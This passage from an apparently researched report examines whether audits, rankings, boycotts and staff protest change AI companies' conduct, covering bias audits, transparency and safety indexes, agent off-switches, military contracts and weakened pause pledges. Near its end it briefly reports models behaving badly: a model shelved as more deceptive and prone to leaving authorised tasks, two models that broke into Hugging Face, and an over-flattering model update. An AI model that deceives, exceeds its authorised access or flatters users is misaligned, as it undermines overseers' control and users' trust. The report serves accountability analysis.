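All three companies named in the audit improved most on darker-skinned women, the group it had highlighted, with error rates falling by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon is similar in size to IBM and Microsoft but was not named, and its system still misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

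Amazon and Kairos can't serve as a control group because nobody had tested their software in May 2017. If Amazon's overall error had been 16% then, it would have fallen by about 7 points without anyone naming the company, which is as much as the named companies achieved. The follow-up shows that the unnamed companies were doing worse in August 2018, but we can't tell whether they had improved less.

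Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon after news that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the original audit, so Kairos had felt some of the pressure too. The first test took place seven months before the companies received the paper, so any progress they made in those months counts towards the audit's apparent effect.

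There are still good reasons to think the audit mattered. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and the improvements closely matched the criticism. IBM's new version was ready in time for Buolamwini to present its results alongside the original ones, only two weeks after the newspaper story. IBM had therefore probably started work while bad publicity was only a threat, though it might already have had a new version on the way.

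Megvii's result is harder to interpret because the company had the weakest response to the audit, at least in English, yet its gap shrank by about 30 points. Competition from IBM and Microsoft may have forced it to improve, or this kind of software may have been getting better everywhere. The follow-up is still decent evidence that the audit sped up product changes at IBM and Microsoft.

### What the audit left unchanged

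The change was narrow, and a company that fixes the fault an auditor measures can easily leave similar faults elsewhere. In 2019 NIST, the American standards agency, tested 189 facial recognition programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

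IBM tried to make its software fairer by building a more varied collection of faces, but it used photographs from Flickr without giving the site's users a chance to agree. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) sets out five ethical concerns for auditors of facial analysis, so that their audits don't add to the harm the software does.

All three companies went on selling facial analysis after the 2018 audit. In June 2020, IBM left the market completely, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. By then, civil rights groups, shareholders and a senator, Kamala Harris, had cited Gender Shades. But the companies acted two years after the audit and just after huge protests for racial equality. The audit probably gave critics better arguments, and the protests made the companies act on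 them. IBM may also have had the least to lose, because its product was the weakest of the three in the follow-up.

Campaigners for controllable AI face a harder task than Buolamwini and Gebru did. Fixing the bias in face-analysis software also made it more accurate overall, which customers wanted. But an approval step in an office agent slows the work down, so an audit showing that Larkfield's unattended agent rarely asks permission might attract buyers.

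### Three editions of the Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have graded the developers of large general-purpose models on what they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks 100 yes-or-no questions on matters such as training data, computing power, risk tests and how many people use the model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how the scores have moved:

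| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Material already public | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies wrote for the index | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' own searches for six | About 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came mostly from the new method. The researchers asked each company for a report instead of relying on what it had already published. On average, companies released new information relevant to 16.6 of the 100 questions, which could account for most of the 21-point rise. Three developers earned about half of their points from new information.

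The rise was still real. Companies disclosed things they had previously kept private, such as how much computing power they had used to train a model, in documents that existed only because the researchers had asked for them. Few other cases of outside pressure have such a clear cause. But the companies changed only what they disclosed, and some of the gains were easy. Several companies gained points by explaining that they had not used human labour to create training data.

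The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because Stanford CRFM added questions to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and raised the standard for several old ones. It also graded new companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.5, so they account for nearly 5 of the 17 points lost. Stricter questions must account for some of the rest.

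Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the top three scorers. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only 2. All of them faced the same new questions, so the questions alone are unlikely to explain such different results. Working out how much of the average fall came from companies disclosing less would require grading the 2024 reports by the 2025 rules.

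There is no sign of a newer edition. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published in October, still presents the 2025 results as current.

### Why do the largest developers score in the middle?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, placed in the middle of the ranking in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If journalists write only about the companies at the bottom, a developer with 35 points has little reason to work towards 70.

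IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places, and all sell mainly to businesses. A bank choosing an AI supplier may insist on knowing where the training data came from, whereas someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday probably won't. If that explains their scores, customers' demands influence developers more than public rankings do. But the companies that prepared their own reports also scored much higher, so part of IBM's lead may reflect only the extra effort it put into its report.

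Fear of coming last doesn't affect every company, as the scores of xAI and Midjourney show. Companies that score well also don't always continue to do so. Of the six companies graded in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025.

Even a perfect score would be little evidence that people can control a developer's agents. Larkfield could earn full marks by describing an agent in detail, even if nobody supervised it. One of the 100 questions is about the technical protocols a model supports for agents, but none is about whether a user can pause an agent or overrule it.

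### Promises to the White House

Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to have testers attack their models before release, to label AI-generated images and to share information about risks. The Biden administration created no system for checking whether they kept these promises.

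In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They used the wording of the commitments to split them into 30 indicators, then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they did not. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

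Companies scored worst on the commitment to secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

A zero meant only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in public, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some signatories also develop few models, so they have few weights to protect. Still, most companies didn't even say that they had a programme to detect insider threats, which a company could surely disclose without helping a thief.

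The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because it measures disclosure at only one point in time. OpenAI could have earned its 83% by continuing what it was doing before July 2023. To test whether the commitments had an effect, researchers would have to grade the companies on documents from before they signed, and compare their progress with that of similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recognize this limitation, and recommend that future commitments require each company to report what it did differently because of its promise.

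The members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places among the White House signatories, but most of them came in the middle of the Transparency Index. One reason is that the signatories also included firms such as Palantir and Salesforce, which publish less about AI safety than the frontier developers do. A company's rank depends partly on which other companies are assessed, so rank alone is a bad guide to conduct.

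### A campaign group's report card

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, also grades AI companies roughly twice a year. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas, from risk testing to whistleblower protection. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then awarded letter grades in the areas they knew best. FLI averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

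| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (an A+ is 4.3) | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

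The last column, which grades each company's plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, is the closest to what campaigners care about most. No company scored above a D+.

Between winter and summer, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. Some of these changes were tiny. OpenAI missed a C+, which begins at 2.3, by 0.02, and Meta reached its D+ by the same margin. FLI also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. Either change could have moved a score by a few hundredths even if the company's behaviour stayed the same. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss because they are larger.

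Meta improved partly by publishing a fuller safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and how it will respond to them. This is a change in disclosure, and FLI's ranking may not have caused it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, and a company that must write such a document for regulators would probably do so without a ranking.

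The most important change was for the worse. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, for different reasons. FLI had been grading companies since 2024, so its grades evidently weren't enough to make them keep those pledges. The experts criticised the retreat, but a company can lose marks for breaking a promise and still rank first, and Anthropic kept both its C+ and its first place.

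### Should a campaigner also be the grader?

FLI has an interest in the results, because low grades support its case for regulation. It also scores companies on whether they have endorsed its Statement on Superintelligence and on whether they answered its survey.

These two indicators are among ten in the information sharing area, which makes up a sixth of the overall grade. If the experts weighted the ten equally, the two together could shift a company's score by at most 0.14. That wouldn't bring Mistral close to Anthropic, but it is seven times the margin by which OpenAI lost its C+. FLI could remove the doubt by dropping both indicators from the grade and reporting them separately.

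The outside panel is a partial safeguard. It includes respected researchers such as Stuart Russell, and FLI publishes the evidence it gave the panel. But FLI chose the panel, the indicators and the evidence. The panel also includes Sneha Revanur, who runs an advocacy group, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public warning about AI risk. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the campaigners marked more harshly than the other panelists. Publishing the grades without names would help.

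FLI campaigns on AI, but its grades can still be right. The universities' Transparency Index, which used different questions and graders, also put xAI and Mistral near the bottom. IBM tops the Transparency Index but isn't in FLI's ranking, because FLI selects companies at or near the frontier.

One advantage of the indicator on the superintelligence statement is that it concerns what a company aims to build, while nearly all the others concern how carefully the company proceeds. But a company could get credit for signing the statement without changing its plans, and FLI acknowledges that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful.

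### How does a ranking reach a company?

Few executives will change a product because of a poor grade, so rankings need other people to use them. A study of an older ranking shows why this often fails. Ranking Digital Rights has graded large technology and telecoms companies on privacy and freedom of expression for about a decade. Kogen, a researcher at Temple University, evaluated it in 2018 and interviewed 14 civil society organisations for *From Statistics to Stories* (2024).

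Kogen concluded that a ranking can give activists three things they need to get into the news. The first is legitimacy, because journalists who distrust an activist may trust a careful method. The second is a ready-made story, since shrinking newsrooms can't afford to investigate every company. The third is flexibility, because a group that promotes democracy and a group that protects children can each pick out the scores that matter to them.

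But many of the organisations didn't know how to use the data. Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements* explains that each edition contained tens of thousands of data points, and that the organisations had small, overworked staffs. They wanted somebody else to turn the numbers into stories. Kogen thinks they could often manage by comparing companies on a single indicator, such as whether a company tells users when its terms change.

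A campaign for controllable AI could apply this by asking, "Which of these five agents can you stop halfway through a task?" The answer would be easier to report than an average of 37 indicators. However, Kogen's interviews cover how activists use rankings, not whether companies respond.

Ranking Digital Rights' own evidence is mixed. Its rankings may have contributed to early progress, but a decade of them did not make that progress permanent. The organisation credits itself with helping to create a "race to the top" that led to companies' first transparency reports, and says that shareholders have increasingly cited its data in their proposals. Those proposals rarely pass, as the votes at Meta and Alphabet showed. In 2025, when it graded the largest technology companies for the first time in three years, it found that they were stagnating and in some cases becoming less transparent (Ranking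 Digital Rights, 2025).

### Safety-washing and scoring for its own sake

Safety-washing is difficult to prove, because an accuser needs evidence of both how safe a company looks and how safe it is.

IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test on its new software and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. This choice can be defended, since a customer could also ignore uncertain answers. But a reader who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the error rate for these women was about a fifth of what the outside test found.

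The FLI panel accuses leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI of reassuring the public in ways that don't match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on new laws. Wang and colleagues say that simply joining a voluntary scheme can create an impression of action when nothing has changed.

Rankings can make this worse by rewarding whatever is easy to score. The Future of Life Institute tells each company how to raise its future grade "with relatively modest effort". Some of its recommendations would take much more effort, such as that Anthropic restore its pledge to pause, but others mainly require documents, such as a published whistleblower policy. Suppose a ranking gave Larkfield one point for each of seven documents and one for each of three product features. Two writers could raise the company's score from 0 to 70% without changing the agent, and the company could then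 advertise that score on its website.

Supporters of rankings reply that a document written for the wrong reason can still be useful. Once Larkfield has published its procedure for shutting down a faulty agent, a journalist can ask why the company didn't follow it, and a customer can cite it in court. This argument is good where outsiders can find out what happened, but much weaker for what goes on inside a laboratory.

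Rankers can also make their questions harder each year, as the Transparency Index did. That stops companies from collecting easy points, but it makes scores harder to compare over time, as the disputed fall from 58 to 41 shows. A ranker could keep a few questions fixed to measure progress and change the rest to discourage gaming.

Auditors can best respond by measuring the outcome that matters. Microsoft may have reduced its errors only to avoid embarrassment, but darker-skinned women still benefited. Even when auditors measure the right thing, they have to keep some of the test secret. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't give the companies their photographs before the follow-up, but their paper contained enough detail for a determined company to rebuild the test and train its software to pass it.

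### Does anyone measure control directly?

The closest attempt is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used AI agents on sale at the end of 2025. These include the agent's level of autonomy on the five-level scale described earlier, which actions need the user's approval, and whether the user can stop the agent.

Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that can work on their own had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a manager who had a problem with one agent could only stop every agent at once or withdraw that agent from use.

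Approval steps varied even more. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks before it completes a purchase. Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, works by itself once the user has typed a request, and the user can't easily redirect it until it finishes. HubSpot's agents require approval by default, but they can skip it when an event such as a database change triggers them.

IBM has the highest score in the history of the Transparency Index, 95 out of 100, but it also sells one of the four agents with no documented off-switch. The index grades what IBM discloses about its main model, and the agent is a separate product, so a high transparency score can mislead a buyer who wants control.

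Staufer and colleagues relied on manuals, websites and demonstrations and did not run tests, so they could have missed an undocumented stop button or counted one that does not work. They sent their findings to the companies for correction, but only four gave substantive comments in the four weeks allowed. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, and only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself and not just the model inside it. They call this a weaker form of safety-washing, in which companies publish general principles but are selective about the evidence needed to assess the risks.

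The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered more agents in less depth, so comparing the two editions can't show whether agents were becoming easier to control. It too found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety, so there is no sign that it shamed developers into disclosing more.

Laboratory tests don't fill the gap either. According to *Defining AI Agents*, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests. These can show that an agent can finish a task alone, but not that a person could have stopped it halfway.

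### An audit of control

Gender Shades suggests a better way to audit AI agents. Auditors could give every agent the same office tasks and count the risky actions it takes without asking. They could also press the stop button during a payment and time how long the agent takes to halt, or check whether it switches datasets when told to. They would then send each company its results privately, name the companies publicly after two months, and repeat the tests six months later.

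To avoid the weakness in the original follow-up, the auditors would need to test every company's agents at the start and choose at random which companies to name. They could then compare how much the named and unnamed companies' agents improved, as well as their final scores.

Such an experiment would be cheap compared with an advertising campaign, but the small number of products would limit what it could prove. Suppose the auditors named 15 of the 30 agents in the latest survey and did not name the other 15. If nine of the named agents and three of the unnamed ones then gained a working stop button, even that threefold difference would narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time.

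Keeping quiet also raises an ethical problem, because customers of the unnamed companies would go on using agents that the auditors knew were hard to stop. The unnamed companies would also read the news, and if they fixed their own agents for fear of being named next, the difference between the two groups would shrink and the auditors would underestimate their own influence.

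## Do boycotts, staff protest and public criticism change company decisions?

Customers, employees and critics have sometimes changed an AI company's decision within days, mostly when the company had little to lose by giving in. They have been far less successful at holding companies to expensive promises. The best-documented case is a dispute over military AI in February and March 2026. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI signed a deal, and a boycott of ChatGPT followed.

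### Anthropic refuses and OpenAI signs

In 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to develop AI prototypes for the American military. Early the next year the Pentagon tried to extend these agreements to its classified networks, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes", or he would end its contract and label it a national security risk (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

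Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to power such weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

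OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two red lines and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language OpenAI published was looser than the red lines. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The surveillance clause covered Americans' "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that this left the Pentagon free to use location records and browsing data bought from brokers.

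OpenAI responds that it has other protections. Its own security-cleared staff monitor the work, and its models run only in the cloud. OpenAI believes a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The cloud restriction is a real obstacle, but a drone with a reliable data link might not need an onboard model.

### How big was the boycott?

A group called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT, and it wanted more than a better contract. Common Dreams' *'Don't Support Bootlickers'* quotes the group as writing, "We can push OpenAI over the edge." According to Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*, the group's website also complained about political donations by OpenAI's leaders and a CV-screening tool for immigration officers. Some people who joined may therefore have cared little about autonomous weapons.

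The most widely repeated figure comes from Lee (2026), an analyst at the market research firm Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* reported that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to just under four times Friday's number. The percentage alone doesn't show how many people removed the app, and they could have been a small share of users. If one user in 1,000 removed it on Friday, about four in 1,000 did so on Saturday.

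Lee contrasts the 295% with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days, which is also easy to misread. If uninstalls had grown by 9% every day for 30 days, they would have multiplied thirteenfold. Averages of daily changes tend to run high. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 33% fall returns uninstalls to their starting point, but the two changes average about +8%. Uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March ran at about three times their average for the previous 30 days, which is a more useful comparison.

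The number of Americans using ChatGPT each day fell by 13% that Saturday and by another 5% on Sunday. But it was only 2% lower than the week before, so much of the fall was probably because people work less at weekends.

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reached the top of Apple's American app chart on the same Saturday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times larger than Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%.

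QuitGPT first claimed 1.5 million participants and then more than 2.5 million, but these totals are unverified. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that the larger figure combined people who had cancelled subscriptions, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott, so someone who shared a post but kept paying OpenAI would count. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

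### Did the customers stay away?

Later figures show a lasting gain for Claude but much less clear damage to ChatGPT. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated each app's share of daily American users among leading chatbot apps:

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | About 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT was already losing share before the Pentagon deal, and the decline was no faster afterwards. According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), its share fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February, or about 2.5 percentage points a month, and then by about 2 points a month until April. Worldwide, ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users in May, according to Huang's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

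Claude's growth also has other explanations. It ranked 42nd in Apple's chart before Anthropic ran advertisements during the Super Bowl in February, and it stayed in the top ten afterwards. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* attributes an 11% rise in daily users to the advertisements. Apptopia attributed Claude's success largely to better products and campaigns to get people to install the app. But Apptopia's March figures showed that Claude's daily users had risen by 167% in a month, which looks more like a response to an event than the result of steady improvement.

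The dispute probably introduced many people to Claude, and they then stayed because of the product. By September Claude's share had reached 14.9%, although monthly downloads had fallen to less than half their March peak, according to Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*. Many newcomers also kept using ChatGPT. In the month after downloading Claude, people spent an average of only 13.5% less time on ChatGPT.

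The figures for that first weekend may also reflect opposition to the war with Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* treats the surge in uninstalls as a sign that the war was unpopular. The war may well have made a military contract look worse, but it doesn't explain why so many people chose Claude, whose maker had just refused one.

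### What did OpenAI change?

On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI published new contract language. It barred the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the Pentagon had bought. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use it. Altman told staff that rushing out the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

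There is good evidence that pressure caused this change. Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, according to Axios, and the new wording closed the gap over purchased data that critics had complained about. It is harder to tell whose pressure mattered. Altman may have feared losing researchers more than subscribers. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* notes that employees had publicly questioned the deal too, including the research scientist Aiden McLaughlin, who wrote that he didn't think it was worth it.

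The amendment is closest to a product change, though it narrowed only the permitted uses and left the software the same. It was easy for the Pentagon to accept, since officials said they had never intended to spy on Americans. The clause on autonomous weapons, the part of the dispute most relevant to controllable AI, did not change.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the amendment has lasted. In September, Biddle published a version of the contract that the Pentagon had released after a lawsuit. It called for OpenAI to provide a system with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. But the request covered only final documents, and none of those released was labelled a draft. The government's lawyer confirmed that the published version was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

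A related document suggests that OpenAI agreed to that version on 6 February, three weeks before the boycott. So even if the clause was real, it would not prove that OpenAI broke its March promise, but it would raise doubts about how much the published excerpts reveal. A model that seldom refuses is more obedient, so in one sense the Pentagon was asking for a more controllable product, while the boycotters wanted to limit what the Pentagon could do with it.

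The military could still get AI from other companies after Anthropic refused. By September, Google had updated its contract, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection had signed similar ones, according to Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI*. Anthropic was still fighting the government in court.

Anthropic's red lines also didn't settle how much control people had. According to the Future of Life Institute, an interviewer asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic can meet that standard without knowing how carefully the human considered the decision.

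### Four companies weaken their promises to pause

Criticism failed when it asked companies to keep their pause pledges, which are promises to stop training or releasing models if a stated danger threshold is reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed theirs in similar ways:

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures | February 2026: no promise to stop alone; it may delay if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Stopping alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on |
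| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing any model whose risk stayed "critical" despite safeguards | April 2025: it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Its own safeguards would prevent less harm once such a system was available |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put a model on hold if safeguards were not ready, or add further precautions | 2025: its use of these rules may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | The rules do much less good if only some developers follow them |

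In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. The Future of Life Institute counts Meta among the four developers that have since weakened or voided their pledges.

Their argument is the same as in the earlier two-firm example, where the exposed firm loses business if it alone chooses the safer product. This is a reasonable objection to a single company halting permanently, but a weaker one to a short delay. Anthropic seems to accept this, since in November it introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one, whether or not its rivals did the same.

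The companies now prefer a joint pause. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that the proposals depend on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together under verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to pause first, and the proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

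Reviewers on the institute's panel accused the companies of moving the goalposts, and in November more than 1,000 people signed a statement against Anthropic that cited its retreat. None of the four companies is known to have restored its old pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, who believes its survey of the companies is "already having an impact in internal discussions". His evidence is that more than half of them answered the latest survey. Answering a survey is only a small change in disclosure, and Tegmark has an interest in claiming influence.

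A changed pledge does not show that a company's conduct changed. The companies always judged for themselves whether a model had reached the threshold, so a developer could have kept its old wording and never paused. Law may also have encouraged vaguer promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which makes strict promises riskier to publish. That might help to explain Anthropic's decision in 2026, but not the changes OpenAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025, before the law took effect.

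### Do bad headlines cost money?

Companies can ignore criticism more easily if it doesn't affect their income. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people, nine of them practitioners at AI companies, about involving the public in AI development. An employee of a large company told them that five years of headlines about the industry "didn't affect share price, or revenue".

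This is one person's impression, from interviews that ended in January 2023, and the study was not about autonomous agents. It fits the pause pledges well, since a customer who disliked Anthropic's retreat could only move to developers that had made similar changes. It fits the Pentagon dispute less well, because Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in its app rose by 28% and then 25% on successive days as the dispute peaked. Taking a position can therefore raise revenue, at least briefly, but a company can't count on this. In an Ipsos survey cited by EMARKETER, 56% of American consumers preferred brands to stay neutral on political issues.

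The interviews also suggest that concern for reputation can make companies more secretive. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees were discouraged from publicising their work with the public because they worried about how it would look. The same employee who dismissed the headlines said that AI companies "just look at each other". If so, campaigners may influence a developer more by persuading its closest competitor than by criticising it directly.

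### Google's employees and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The following April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

On 1 June 2018, Google told staff it would not renew its contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a change of course, because Google gave up a line of work. But Google kept seeking other military business, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir.

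Emails from 2017 that *The New York Times* later published support the view that reputation mattered. In them, Google Cloud's chief AI scientist urged colleagues not to mention AI when they announced the contract, because the press would seize on it. Google therefore feared the reaction months before the letter. The contract was also small, reportedly worth about $9 million at first, so Google could afford to lose it and might have fought harder to keep one worth billions.

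Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026.

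Google's employees may have lost some of their power as well. In 2024 the company dismissed dozens of people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Staff who expect to lose their jobs are less likely to organise. But political changes and the money available from defence contracts could be enough to explain the new policy.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

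On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

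The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly against its critics. To assess the two accounts, an independent investigator would need to see what the researchers shared, what they were allowed to share, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who had not criticized it.

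This case falls outside the scale of responses because it was not a campaign with a demand that OpenAI could grant or refuse. It matters because outsiders rely on insiders to learn what happens in a laboratory. The thousands of Google employees who signed the Maven letter protected one another to some extent, since the company could hardly fire them all. A safety researcher who knows about an unreleased model may be one of very few people able to report it, and is much easier to identify.

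### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. Protests began within hours, and the company restored GPT-4o as an option within days (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*).

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the campaign's hashtag over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it, for example in creative work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show what most ChatGPT users wanted.

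Some users demanded control over which model they used, since they had paid for that choice and resented losing it. They were not asking for an AI system that was easier to correct or stop, and many wanted to keep a companion. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o earlier that year for being too flattering, and it presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5. Customer pressure therefore brought back GPT-4o, which OpenAI itself considered worse than GPT-5 in an important respect.

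*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after the users' victory, with about two weeks' notice. Users objected again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That share was low partly because OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default and limited GPT-4o to paying customers.

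The August reversal was a product change, and user pressure is by far the most likely cause, because OpenAI acted quickly and the change closely matched what users had demanded. OpenAI also had a practical reason to reverse, since it later acknowledged that some people needed more time to move their work to the new model. Those people had more time to do so by February. Many of the most determined users may have stayed with ChatGPT throughout, because no other company could sell them GPT-4o.

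### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes the model as more deceptive and as having more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

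OpenAI withheld a product because it was harder to control, which is what campaigners want companies to do. But nobody outside the company had asked it to shelve this model, since the test results were not public. If reputation played a part, it was because OpenAI feared what would happen after a release. It had reason to, because two of its models had broken into Hugging Face in July and the press was following each new incident.

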